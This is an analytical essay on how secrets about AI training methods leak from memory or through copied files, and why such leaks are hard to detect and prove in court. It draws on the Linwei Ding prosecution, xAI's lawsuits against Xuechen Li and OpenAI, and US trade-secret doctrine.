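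The cost of finding out what works is easy to overlook. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost $5.6 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Analysts have estimated that the company spent around $1.6 billion on servers in total, though it also used them for many other purposes.

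### Recovering forgotten settings

Suppose a researcher tells a rival how replay works but has forgotten its three main settings: how often to check for forgetting, how much worse prediction must get to count as forgetting, and how much of each batch to give to old passages. The rival is planning a training run that costs $100 million. Properly tuned replay would cut that cost by 20%, saving $20 million each time the rival trains such a model. These figures, and the larger tests below, are invented to show how the costs compare.

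If each setting has five plausible values, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Testing one combination at 1% of the full run's size would cost $1 million. Testing all of them would cost $125 million, more than the full run, so the rival would start with much smaller tests.

The speedrunning experiment gives a rough price for those. An agent could try up to 20 versions in a run that took about ten hours on eight chips, so each version took about half an hour, or four chip-hours. Testing 125 combinations three times each, to reduce the effect of chance, would take 1,500 chip-hours, or about eight days on eight chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost $4,500.

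The rival could then test the best five combinations at 1% of full size for $5 million, and the best two of those at 5% for $10 million. Replay would cost about $15 million in total, so the rival would recover the cost in the first full run.

How much the rival has to spend on tests depends on what the researcher remembers. If the rival hears only that returning to old text helps, it might have to consider ten principles for choosing the text, each with its own settings. If the researcher roughly remembers the settings, the rival might have only two plausible values to consider for each, and could skip some of the larger tests.

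| What the researcher remembers | Combinations in small tests | Cost of small tests | Tests at 1% of full size | Tests at 5% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to old text helps | 1,250 | $45,000 | 50 | 2 | $60 million |
| The principle | 125 | $4,500 | 5 | 2 | $15 million |
| The principle and rough settings | 8 | About $300 | 2 | 1 | $7 million |

In this example, the principle saves the rival $45 million, and rough settings save another $8 million. A rival who knew only that old text helps would lose money on the first run and need three runs to break even. Knowing which versions failed would also help, since the rival saves $1 million for each one it can leave out of the 1% tests.

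Coding agents hardly change these totals, because nearly all the money goes on the larger tests, which a rival with few chips might not be able to run. The agents would mainly save engineers' time and let the rival start testing sooner. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt to replicate a paper cost about $400 in model fees, so even 100 attempts at writing the replay code would cost only about $40,000.

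The cost in this example depends most on whether small models rank the settings in the same order as large ones. If they do, the rival might skip most of the larger tests and recover the settings for a few thousand dollars. If they don't, it might need to test 25 combinations at 1% instead of five, raising the total from $15 million to $35 million. The rival could also hire the researcher, who might recognise a bad setting from the early results and stop the test before spending much of its budget.

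## Copying leaves evidence that talking does not

When someone copies a secret file, the developer's computers often record who did it and when. A conversation over dinner leaves no such record, so the developer may never learn that an engineer has explained a technique to a rival. This makes leaks from memory harder to respond to. They are also harder to study, because most leaks that reach court left records.

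### Detection, attribution and recovery

After a leak, a developer needs detection, attribution and recovery. Detection means finding out that a secret has leaked. Attribution means working out who leaked it, how, and exactly what they took. Recovery means regaining control of the secret, either by getting every copy back or by stopping other people from using it.

| | Weights | Documents and code | Remembered ideas |
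|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An unusually large transfer may set off an alarm | Logs may record the copying, but it can look like ordinary work | A rival's product or public statements may give a clue |
| Attribution | Few people have access, and logs can show who used it | Logs, copies on a suspect's devices and hidden marks can identify the person | Witnesses, a confession or the recipient's own records |
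| Recovery | Possible while there are only a few copies in known places | The same, but readers may remember the main points | Nobody can delete a memory, though a court might restrict its use |

Evidence of copying quickly becomes less useful if the copies spread. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language models. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta knew about the leak almost at once, but its requests to take down copies didn't stop people from sharing them. Anthropic had a similar problem when the source code of Claude Code leaked.

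A developer may not even detect a leak when someone passes on an idea from memory. Suppose a rival releases a model that is unusually good at retaining what it learned early in training. The developer that invented replay might suspect a leak, but the rival could have had the same idea independently. Even if the developer were certain that someone had talked, 50 engineers might know how replay works, and any of them could have explained it without opening a file.

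Records of copying are only useful if somebody looks at them. In *United States v. Linwei Ding*, the best-documented AI case, Google had the relevant logs for more than a year and a half before it understood what had happened.

### What Linwei Ding copied from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. The charges cover uploads from June 2022 to mid-April 2023.

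Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network, and it restricted its most sensitive documents to staff whose jobs involved them, including Ding. He copied text from the original files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because a PDF of someone's notes looks less suspicious than an internal design document.

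Accounts differ on how much he took, apparently because some count everything and others count only the material said to contain trade secrets. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the government's total at 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The jury had to consider a little over 100 documents.

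The indictment listed seven categories of secrets. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that house those chips and other companies' graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom networking card. None covered model weights or a training recipe.

Like a long training pipeline, Ding's material was too big to memorise but small enough to get past limits designed for weights. At 3,000 characters a page, its 14,000 pages would take around 800 hours to read aloud but only about 42 megabytes to store as plain text. Ding also spread his uploads over nearly a year.

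### How Google found out

Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding did not tell Google about these emails or about Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a company he had founded by the end of May 2023 that planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips.

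Google first noticed Ding's uploading in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told a Google investigator he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave Google. On December 8 he signed an affidavit saying he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information. He didn't mention the earlier uploads or the two companies.

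Google had detected a leak but badly underestimated it. It relied on Ding's own account of what he had taken, and on his signed affidavit for its recovery. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence that he downloaded the earlier collection to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so the download must have come after the affidavit.

The larger leak came to light because Ding had publicly pitched Zhisuan to investors on November 24, at a Beijing conference run by MiraclePlus, a programme that funds startups. Google learned about the pitch around December 29. It cut off his network access, searched his activity history and found the uploads, more than 19 months after they had begun. Investigators also watched footage of the office entrance and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China.

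The rest of the investigation took about two weeks. Google collected his work laptop and phone on January 4, 2024. The FBI searched his home on January 6, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. On January 13 it searched his cloud accounts and found more than 1,000 of the files.

Once Google had a reason to look, it could easily establish from its logs which account had sent which files, and on what dates. If Ding had instead copied nothing and planned to rebuild parts of Google's system from memory, Google would still have heard about the Beijing pitch, but a search of his uploads would have found nothing. He told a Zhisuan chat group in a document that the company had experience with Google's platform and just needed to "replicate and upgrade it", but an engineer with no stolen files could have written the same thing.

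### What the court could prove

At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of trade secrets. In their opening statement, Ding's lawyers accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's rules for employees into criminal laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In closing, they said there was no evidence that he had intended to use the documents for his startup or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

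The jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Seven were for theft of trade secrets, one for each category, and seven for economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. The Justice Department called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on June 29. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he said there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company when he uploaded the files.

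The espionage counts failed largely because of dates. Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in spring 2023, but their evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing in June, they argued that a jury could trace the plan back to May 2022, and that the December download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that prosecutors had never told the jury the download was also a theft.

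On August 20 the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote in the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that the trial evidence "merely suggested" that Ding later intended to make money from the Chinese government, and did not indicate that he planned to give the secrets to anyone in that government.

The upload dates therefore helped both sides. Prosecutors could compare when the copying began with when the job offer from Rongshu came, and the judge could see that the copying stopped before the first evidence of interest in state customers. With a remembered idea, there is often no separate act of taking, because an engineer learns the secret legitimately at work and may decide only years later to use it elsewhere.

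Before sentencing, Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. They said Google had suffered no actual loss and, according to MLex (2026), cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going. That is a fair point about the harm, but it doesn't help Google much with recovery. A company that finds its secrets in someone's cloud account has to act before it knows whether that person can build a business with them.

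On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

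The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press report *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (ABC News, 2026). Ding has appealed his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

On October 19 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected and promised unspecified "necessary measures". *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, sets out the penalties for three MiraclePlus investment partnerships. The penalties block the partnerships'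 property under US jurisdiction and bar Americans from making significant investments in them.

Sanctions like these can make a secret less profitable for its recipients, and in principle a government could also use them after someone leaks a secret from memory. But it would first need to know who had received the secret. In this case, it learned that from an investigation that began with a public pitch and upload logs.

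### Photographs, handwriting and chat messages

Some leaks fall between copying a file and repeating an idea. A person can photograph a screen or take notes by hand without sending anything over the employer's network. The employer's logs may still record who opened the document, but the copy is on a phone or in a notebook that the employer can't see.

In February 2026, US prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers (two sisters and the husband of one of them) with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and taking some of the material to Iran. The case concerns processors for phones and computers, including their security and cryptography, rather than methods for training AI. Prosecutors say the group first sent hundreds of files to a messaging platform. Google's security systems detected one engineer's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off that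 engineer's access.

According to the charges, the three then photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential material from Google and another company. The night before the married couple travelled to Iran in December 2023, one of them allegedly took about 24 pictures of the other's work screen. Prosecutors say those pictures were opened in Iran on a device linked to the person who took them.

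If the allegations are true, photographing the screens avoided the system that had caught the file transfers, but it left new evidence on the photographer's own devices. A phone normally records when it took each picture. Investigators need a reason to examine the phone, though, and the group had already attracted attention by transferring files. Someone who had used only a camera might not have alerted Google.

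Copying by hand leaves even less evidence. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors indicted ten people over the leak of Samsung's process for making advanced memory chips to ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese chipmaker. They said that one researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before moving to ChangXin. Hundreds of exact steps are too many to memorise, so the researcher needed notes, which investigators can find and compare with the original. Anyone trying to leak a long training recipe would face the same problem.

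The same researcher could have explained one or two important steps from memory. A leaker who needs the full recipe is therefore more likely to leave evidence than one who needs only the main idea. The earlier experiments with coding agents suggest that the main idea is becoming more useful by itself.

When employees discuss their work in writing, they also create a record that can leak without any of them intending it. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

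Because OpenAI's employees had typed these discussions, a hacker could read the whole record at once, whereas a spy would have needed months in the company's offices to overhear them. The written record presumably also helped OpenAI work out what the hacker might have seen, which it could not have done for overheard conversations. A developer that keeps sensitive discussions out of writing leaves less for hackers to steal, but its own investigators also have less evidence to examine.

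OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, reportedly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach only because people later told a reporter.

### Marked documents and what they can trace

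If a leaked document turns up, the developer can try to work out whose copy it was. The simplest way is to print each reader's name across every page of their copy, or show it faintly over the text on screen so that it appears in any photograph. A thief who notices the name can crop it out or blur it, so some organisations hide the mark in the text itself.

Elon Musk has said that Tesla once traced a leaked email by sending apparently identical copies that had either one or two spaces between sentences. Each gap can carry one binary digit, so ten gaps allow 2^10, or 1,024, patterns, enough to give every member of a large research staff a different copy. The sender can also encode digits by choosing between synonyms, such as "often" and "frequently", and those choices survive if someone retypes the text.

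A document needs more than ten marks if the leaker might publish only part of it. Suppose the developer puts 96 marks in the twelve-page design document for replay, eight on each page, and gives each of 50 engineers a random pattern. One leaked page would match the leaker's copy exactly. Each innocent engineer's copy would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching too, so the expected number of innocent matches is 49/256, or about 0.2. The developer would usually be left with one suspect. A leaked sentence with a single mark would rule out only about half the engineers.

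Two engineers who compare their copies can do better, because they will find an average of four differences on each page and can change them. They can't see the four marks on which their copies agree, but on a single page those marks would also match an average of three innocent engineers. Across all twelve pages, though, the two copies would share about 48 marks, far too many for an innocent person to match by chance. Tracing therefore works best on long, exact copies like those Ding made. Pasting text into another application, as he did, may remove hidden information attached to a file, but it doesn't change the wording.

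Developers can mark weights in a similar way. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a language model from the French developer Mistral appeared online under another name. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked. The watermark could help identify who leaked the model, but it could not help recover it, since people had already downloaded it.

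Paraphrasing removes all of these marks because it changes the wording while keeping the meaning. An engineer who explains replay in conversation doesn't reproduce the number of spaces or the choice between "often" and "frequently". Someone with a stolen document can easily get the same protection by asking a language model to rewrite it.

A mark survives a paraphrase only if it is part of the meaning. For example, the developer could tell one team to check for forgetting every 1,000 training steps and another to check every 1,040, if the difference had no noticeable effect on the model. But the mark is lost if someone remembers the setting as "about a thousand." The teams may also compare notes and assume that one document contains a mistake. Larger differences would be easier to remember, but they might make one team's model worse.

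The developer would also have to find out which setting the rival used. That setting would probably be in the rival's private code, so even a mark that someone remembered would be of little use until a lawsuit, a raid or another leak exposed the code.

### Why prosecutions can't measure leaks by memory

The Ding case, the photographed screens and the Samsung notes all involve artifacts. They are poor evidence that thieves usually take artifacts or that leaks from memory are rare, because a leak that leaves no evidence rarely leads to a prosecution.

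A simple calculation shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose that one in ten copied leaks ends in a prosecution, but only one in a thousand leaks from memory does. These rates are invented. For every thousand leaks, prosecutors would then bring the following numbers of cases on average:

| True share of leaks by memory | Cases about memory | Cases about copying | Share of cases about memory |
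|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 90 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |

Now suppose someone examines ten prosecutions and all of them involve copying. The chance of this result is 99% if memory accounts for 10% of leaks, 90% if it accounts for half, and 42% if it accounts for 90%. The result would hardly distinguish between these possibilities.

The chances of prosecution are unknown and depend on several decisions after the leak. The employer has to notice the leak and choose to report it, which OpenAI did not do in 2023. Prosecutors then need to think they can prove a crime. Whether the law protects a remembered secret at all is a separate question, which has come up in lawsuits by Musk's company xAI over departing engineers.

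Prosecutions may give a misleading picture of copying too, because more careful thieves are less likely to appear in the records. Ding was an unusually visible suspect. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology. The ruling that acquitted Ding of espionage called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

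An earlier Google case also began by chance. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in Google's self-driving car project, left in 2016 and soon joined Uber. Waymo, which grew out of that project, said in a 2017 lawsuit that a supplier had accidentally copied one of its employees into an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own. Waymo then searched its records and found that Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving. He later pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* records a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in 2021.

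In both cases, Google or Waymo learned the full extent of the copying only after a misdirected email or a public pitch prompted it to recheck the logs. There may be many other cases of copying in which no such clue appeared.

Better evidence on leaks from memory would have to come from people or records that were not selected because of a suspicious file transfer. Researchers could, for example, anonymously survey engineers who have changed jobs. Engineers may not want to admit to sharing secrets, but a researcher can protect them by asking each one to toss a coin privately, say "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" from any one engineer then doesn't prove that they shared secrets.

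If 600 of 1,000 engineers say "yes", about 500 of them said so because their coin landed heads. The other 100 come from the roughly 500 engineers who answered truthfully, which suggests that about 20% have shared a secret from memory. Chance could shift that estimate by about six percentage points either way. The survey would still miss engineers who didn't realise that a technique was secret, and it would count a trivial tip and a major breakthrough equally.

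A developer could also examine the logs of a random sample of departing employees, including those nobody suspected. This would give a much better estimate of how many people copy files. It wouldn't directly count leaks from memory, but researchers could study whether rivals gain from hiring people for whom a thorough search found no copying. Studies of job moves already partly address this question by measuring what happens to firms after they hire.

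The most direct evidence may be in the recipient's records. An engineer who describes replay in an interview leaves no trace at the old employer, but the interviewer may write it down or message colleagues about it. The investigation of the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs depended on evidence of this kind. Decoded Soviet telegrams led investigators to him in 1949, and he confessed early the next year, more than four years after he described the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

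## Where the law separates a trade secret from what an employee knows

Even if a developer finds out that one of its engineers has explained replay to a rival, it may have no legal remedy. US courts treat a memorized secret as a trade secret, but they also let workers take their general skill and experience to a new job. The engineer remembers both, and it can be hard to tell them apart.

### What the developer has to prove

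Section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code defines a trade secret for federal purposes. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, including methods and techniques. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. It can be "tangible or intangible", and it doesn't matter whether or how it is stored, so replay could qualify even if nobody had written it down.

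The limit that keeps general skill outside trade secret protection comes mostly from judges, who have long refused to let employers claim the ordinary know-how of a trade. It isn't clear how they would apply that limit to replay. The exact settings look like a trade secret, and so does the principle if nobody has published it. Being able to recognise early in a run that the program is mistaking noise for forgetting looks more like skill, especially if it would help with other training methods.

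Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model law behind most state trade secret statutes, proof that a process doesn't work can be a valuable secret. But an engineer who remembers that one version of replay failed can hardly be expected to try it again for a new employer.

The developer also has to prove misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it improperly, or disclosing or using it without the owner's consent. Judge Rita Lin, who has handled two lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI over departing staff, listed these forms of misappropriation in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026).

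Someone who copies files without permission may have acquired them improperly, even if they never use or disclose them. In Linwei Ding's criminal case, copying alone was enough for the theft convictions. But an engineer who learned about replay by working on it acquired the secret properly, so the developer has to show that the engineer later disclosed or used it, or threatens to.

### Memorized secrets are still secrets

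Two state supreme courts have considered employees who relied on memory. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), employees of an insurance agency in Washington State left for a competitor and approached the agency's clients. The trial judge awarded damages for the use of written client information but not for soliciting clients from memory. The state's supreme court rejected that distinction because the statute protects the information itself, whatever its form.

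In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a client list doesn't stop being a trade secret when somebody memorizes it. Robert Martin worked for an Ohio firm that administered pension plans, and he had not signed a non-compete agreement. He set up his own firm, resigned without taking any documents, and used his memory of the old firm's client list to win 15 of its clients. Martin had to pay about $26,000.

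The reasoning in these cases should also apply to a training method, but client lists are much easier to judge. A list has clear limits, so a court can separate it from a salesperson's general skill. The employer can also see its clients leave. If an engineer used replay at a rival, the original developer could not name any clients it had lost as a result, and the method would be inside the rival's private code.

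### Predicting what a new employee will do

A former employer can go to court before anyone uses the secret. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may restrict someone's new job because they could not do it without relying on the old employer's secrets. The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager in California, left for Quaker Oats, which owned the competing drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year.

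A federal appeals court, applying Illinois law, upheld an order that kept Redmond out of his job at Quaker for about five months and permanently barred him from disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. PepsiCo did not need to prove that he had taken its plans on paper, because the court agreed that he would inevitably draw on what he knew unless he had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". The court also relied on evidence that he had not been candid about his own plans.

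The doctrine reflects a real feature of memory. An engineer who knows that replay works can't choose a training method as if they had never heard of it. But the same is true of almost everyone who is good at a job and moves to a similar one, so applying the doctrine broadly could stop people from changing employers even if they had done nothing wrong.

A California appeals court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002) because it would in effect impose a non-compete after the fact. Douglas Whyte, a sales executive at a lock maker, had moved to its competitor Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. California law voids nearly all non-competes, with exceptions such as the sale of a business, so a California developer generally can't stop an engineer from joining a rival just because of what the engineer knows.

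Federal law takes a similar approach. Under section 1836, which lets companies sue over trade secrets, a judge can prohibit threatened misappropriation but can't stop someone from taking a new job. Any conditions the judge places on that job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The order also can't conflict with state laws that protect the right to work in one's profession.

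### The files Xuechen Li allegedly took

xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its early engineers, on August 28, 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li joined in February 2024, when the company had about 20 engineers, and helped develop and train its Grok models. The work gave Li access to components across all of xAI's technology.

xAI said that Li copied confidential files from a work laptop to a personal storage system on July 25, 2025, the day Li received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. Li allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted browser history and system logs. Li resigned three days later and had an offer from OpenAI, with a start date of August 19. xAI later alleged that the upload contained its entire source code.

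Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* also describes meetings on August 14 and 15 at which, according to xAI, Li admitted the theft, including in a handwritten note. Li then gave xAI permission to search various devices and accounts, but had allegedly changed the password to an important account a few days earlier. Li has denied wrongdoing.

Li's confidentiality agreement defined confidential information to include ideas, techniques and know-how as well as files, and the duty to protect it continued after Li left. But a broad definition in a contract can't turn ordinary skill into a trade secret, and in California an agreement broad enough to keep someone out of their profession might be void.

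On September 2, Judge Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a fuller hearing. Li's lawyer had accepted that the judge would issue one but raised concerns about self-incrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued.

Li then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, including who might have received its data. On September 9 the judge ordered Li to testify but allowed objections to individual questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. Such refusals are a particular problem when secrets leak through conversation, because the person who talked may be the only witness the former employer can identify.

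The suit against Li was still active in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). The suit mainly alleges copying. xAI's separate suit against OpenAI came closer to testing what happens when someone explains secret work to a rival.

### Why the suit against OpenAI failed

xAI filed that suit in September 2025, after eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI. It accused OpenAI of recruiting them to get its secrets. Besides Li, its main example was Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who had allegedly used Apple's AirDrop to copy source code to a personal device about a month before starting at OpenAI.

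xAI also alleged that Li gave OpenAI a presentation containing confidential information while interviewing on July 13, before the alleged upload. In OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), the company said that evidence would show the presentation never happened. It added that even if it had, xAI had not identified the secrets Li revealed or explained how OpenAI should have recognised them.

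OpenAI denied acquiring or using any of xAI's secrets. It said that Li had never worked there, that Fraiture had deleted the copied files before joining, and that xAI was suing to intimidate employees who wanted to leave. A recruiter had sent Li a link to cloud storage, but OpenAI said the link led only to recruitment paperwork.

The recruiter wrote "nw!" to Li about four hours after one of the alleged downloads. xAI interpreted this as "no way!", an excited reaction to getting xAI's code, while OpenAI said it meant "no worries" (Belanger, 2026, *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules*).

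Judge Lin dismissed the suit on February 24, 2026, but gave xAI three weeks to revise it. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's specific factual claims are true and asks whether they make its case plausible. Lin found that xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. Even on xAI's reading of "nw!", nothing suggested that the recruiter had asked for the code or received it.

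She also refused to hold OpenAI responsible for files that new employees had taken. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) quotes her finding that "mere possession" of trade secrets isn't misappropriation. She reasoned that otherwise a company could be liable whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from their last job, even if nobody used the files.

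One of the weaker allegations is the most relevant to knowledge people carry in memory. A finance executive learned about AI data centres at xAI, moved to OpenAI, and responded with hostility when xAI asked about confidentiality. Lin said that neither the hostility nor the executive's lack of earlier experience with data centres showed that the executive had used xAI's secrets. Belanger suggests that xAI might have had a better case if OpenAI's data-centre strategy had suddenly started to resemble xAI's.

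xAI asked for six more months to investigate. Lin refused, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

The revised complaint, filed in March, focused on Li's alleged presentation. xAI now said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques that Li understood. It argued that OpenAI wanted secrets about Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous July, because OpenAI's next ChatGPT update could not compete on complex reasoning. Such techniques are insights that an engineer might partly explain in an interview.

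On June 15 Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't bring the same claims again. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), she called asking a candidate about previous work "a routine part of the hiring process" and said such questions alone didn't imply that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything confidential. *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Stempel, 2026) reports that she also found no adequate basis for saying that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets.

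Her reasoning protects ordinary interviews. An employer can't judge a researcher without asking what they have worked on, and a candidate who has spent years on secret projects may have little else to discuss. But a good answer to a routine question could contain the whole idea of replay. If the interviewers don't realise that it's secret, the rival may not be liable for acquiring it, although the candidate may have broken a confidentiality agreement.

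Some interviews are still risky. A company that asked for a competitor's unpublished settings, or used them after being told they were secret, would be in a much weaker position. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) describes a California case in which a federal judge barred a company from using or disclosing confidential data it had allegedly obtained by interviewing, and later hiring, a competitor's employee.

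The dismissals establish that xAI could not describe enough evidence of wrongdoing by OpenAI to continue. This is a real weakness in xAI's accusation, but it does not rule out that secrets reached OpenAI, because a leak by conversation could easily produce an equally weak complaint.

### Proving that a rival used a training method

If xAI's suit had continued, xAI would have had to show that OpenAI acquired, disclosed or used its secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the US law firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that use is unusually hard to prove in AI. Even a model's developers can't fully explain how it produces its answers, so an outsider may be unable to trace one of its abilities to a stolen file or method.

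That argument confuses identifying replay's effects in a finished model's weights with proving that the rival used replay. Even if nobody can identify those effects, the rival's code, experiment records and messages might clearly show that it used replay during training. The bigger obstacle is getting access to those records. A plaintiff normally obtains them through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence, but it first has to describe facts that make misappropriation plausible.

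Courts accept indirect evidence. In a 2019 case that Beck Reed Riden discusses, the self-driving car company WeRide accused a former executive of taking its source code to a new competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after the executive's last day, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed them independently so quickly. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual position on the roof as WeRide, a position WeRide's code required. The judge found this enough for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial.

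In another case, the software company Autodesk pointed out that a competitor's product had the same peculiar bugs as its own. Shared bugs are evidence of copied code, but an engineer who explains replay from memory won't pass on the original program's bugs, because the rival will write new code and may choose different settings.

Fast development is also becoming weaker evidence of theft, because coding agents can speed up a company that had the idea independently just as much as one that stole it. An expert might once have said that ten weeks was impossibly fast for a new training method. That would be harder to say in late 2026, although large training runs still take time.

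The possibility of independent discovery makes the inference weaker still. Section 1839 expressly says that independent derivation is not an improper way to obtain a secret. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a newly hired engineer told the rival about replay, and that a rival who had been told would adopt it within a year 90% of the time. A year later, the developer learns that the rival is using replay. How likely it is that the engineer talked depends on how often rivals find the idea for themselves:

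| Chance that a rival finds and adopts replay independently within a year | Chance that the engineer talked, given that the rival uses replay |
|---|---|
| 5% | 89% |
| 40% | 49% |

In the second case, the leak contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 to the chance that the rival uses replay, and independent discovery contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that its claim is more likely than not. Even proof that the rival uses replay would not be enough for this developer, because a leak would still be slightly less likely than independent discovery. The percentages are invented, but they show why a method that many researchers are close to finding is hard to protect in court.

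The developer would have a stronger case if the rival had also adopted several of its arbitrary choices, since five matching unusual settings would be hard to explain as coincidence, though one might be. People are most likely to forget these details, so the leaks that are easiest to prove tend to involve written notes or copied files.

### What a court can order

The order against Li shows how differently a court can treat files and memories. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), issued by Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave Li three business days to hand over personal devices and online accounts for an examination lasting up to 14 days. Li also had to return papers and list every place that had held xAI's confidential information. Investigators could then find and delete xAI's files.

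The judge could protect what Li remembered only by restricting Li's work and speech. The judge barred Li from any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with a competitor's employees, suppliers, consultants or customers. Because the ban included customers, it might, read literally, have covered conversations with a friend who paid for ChatGPT.

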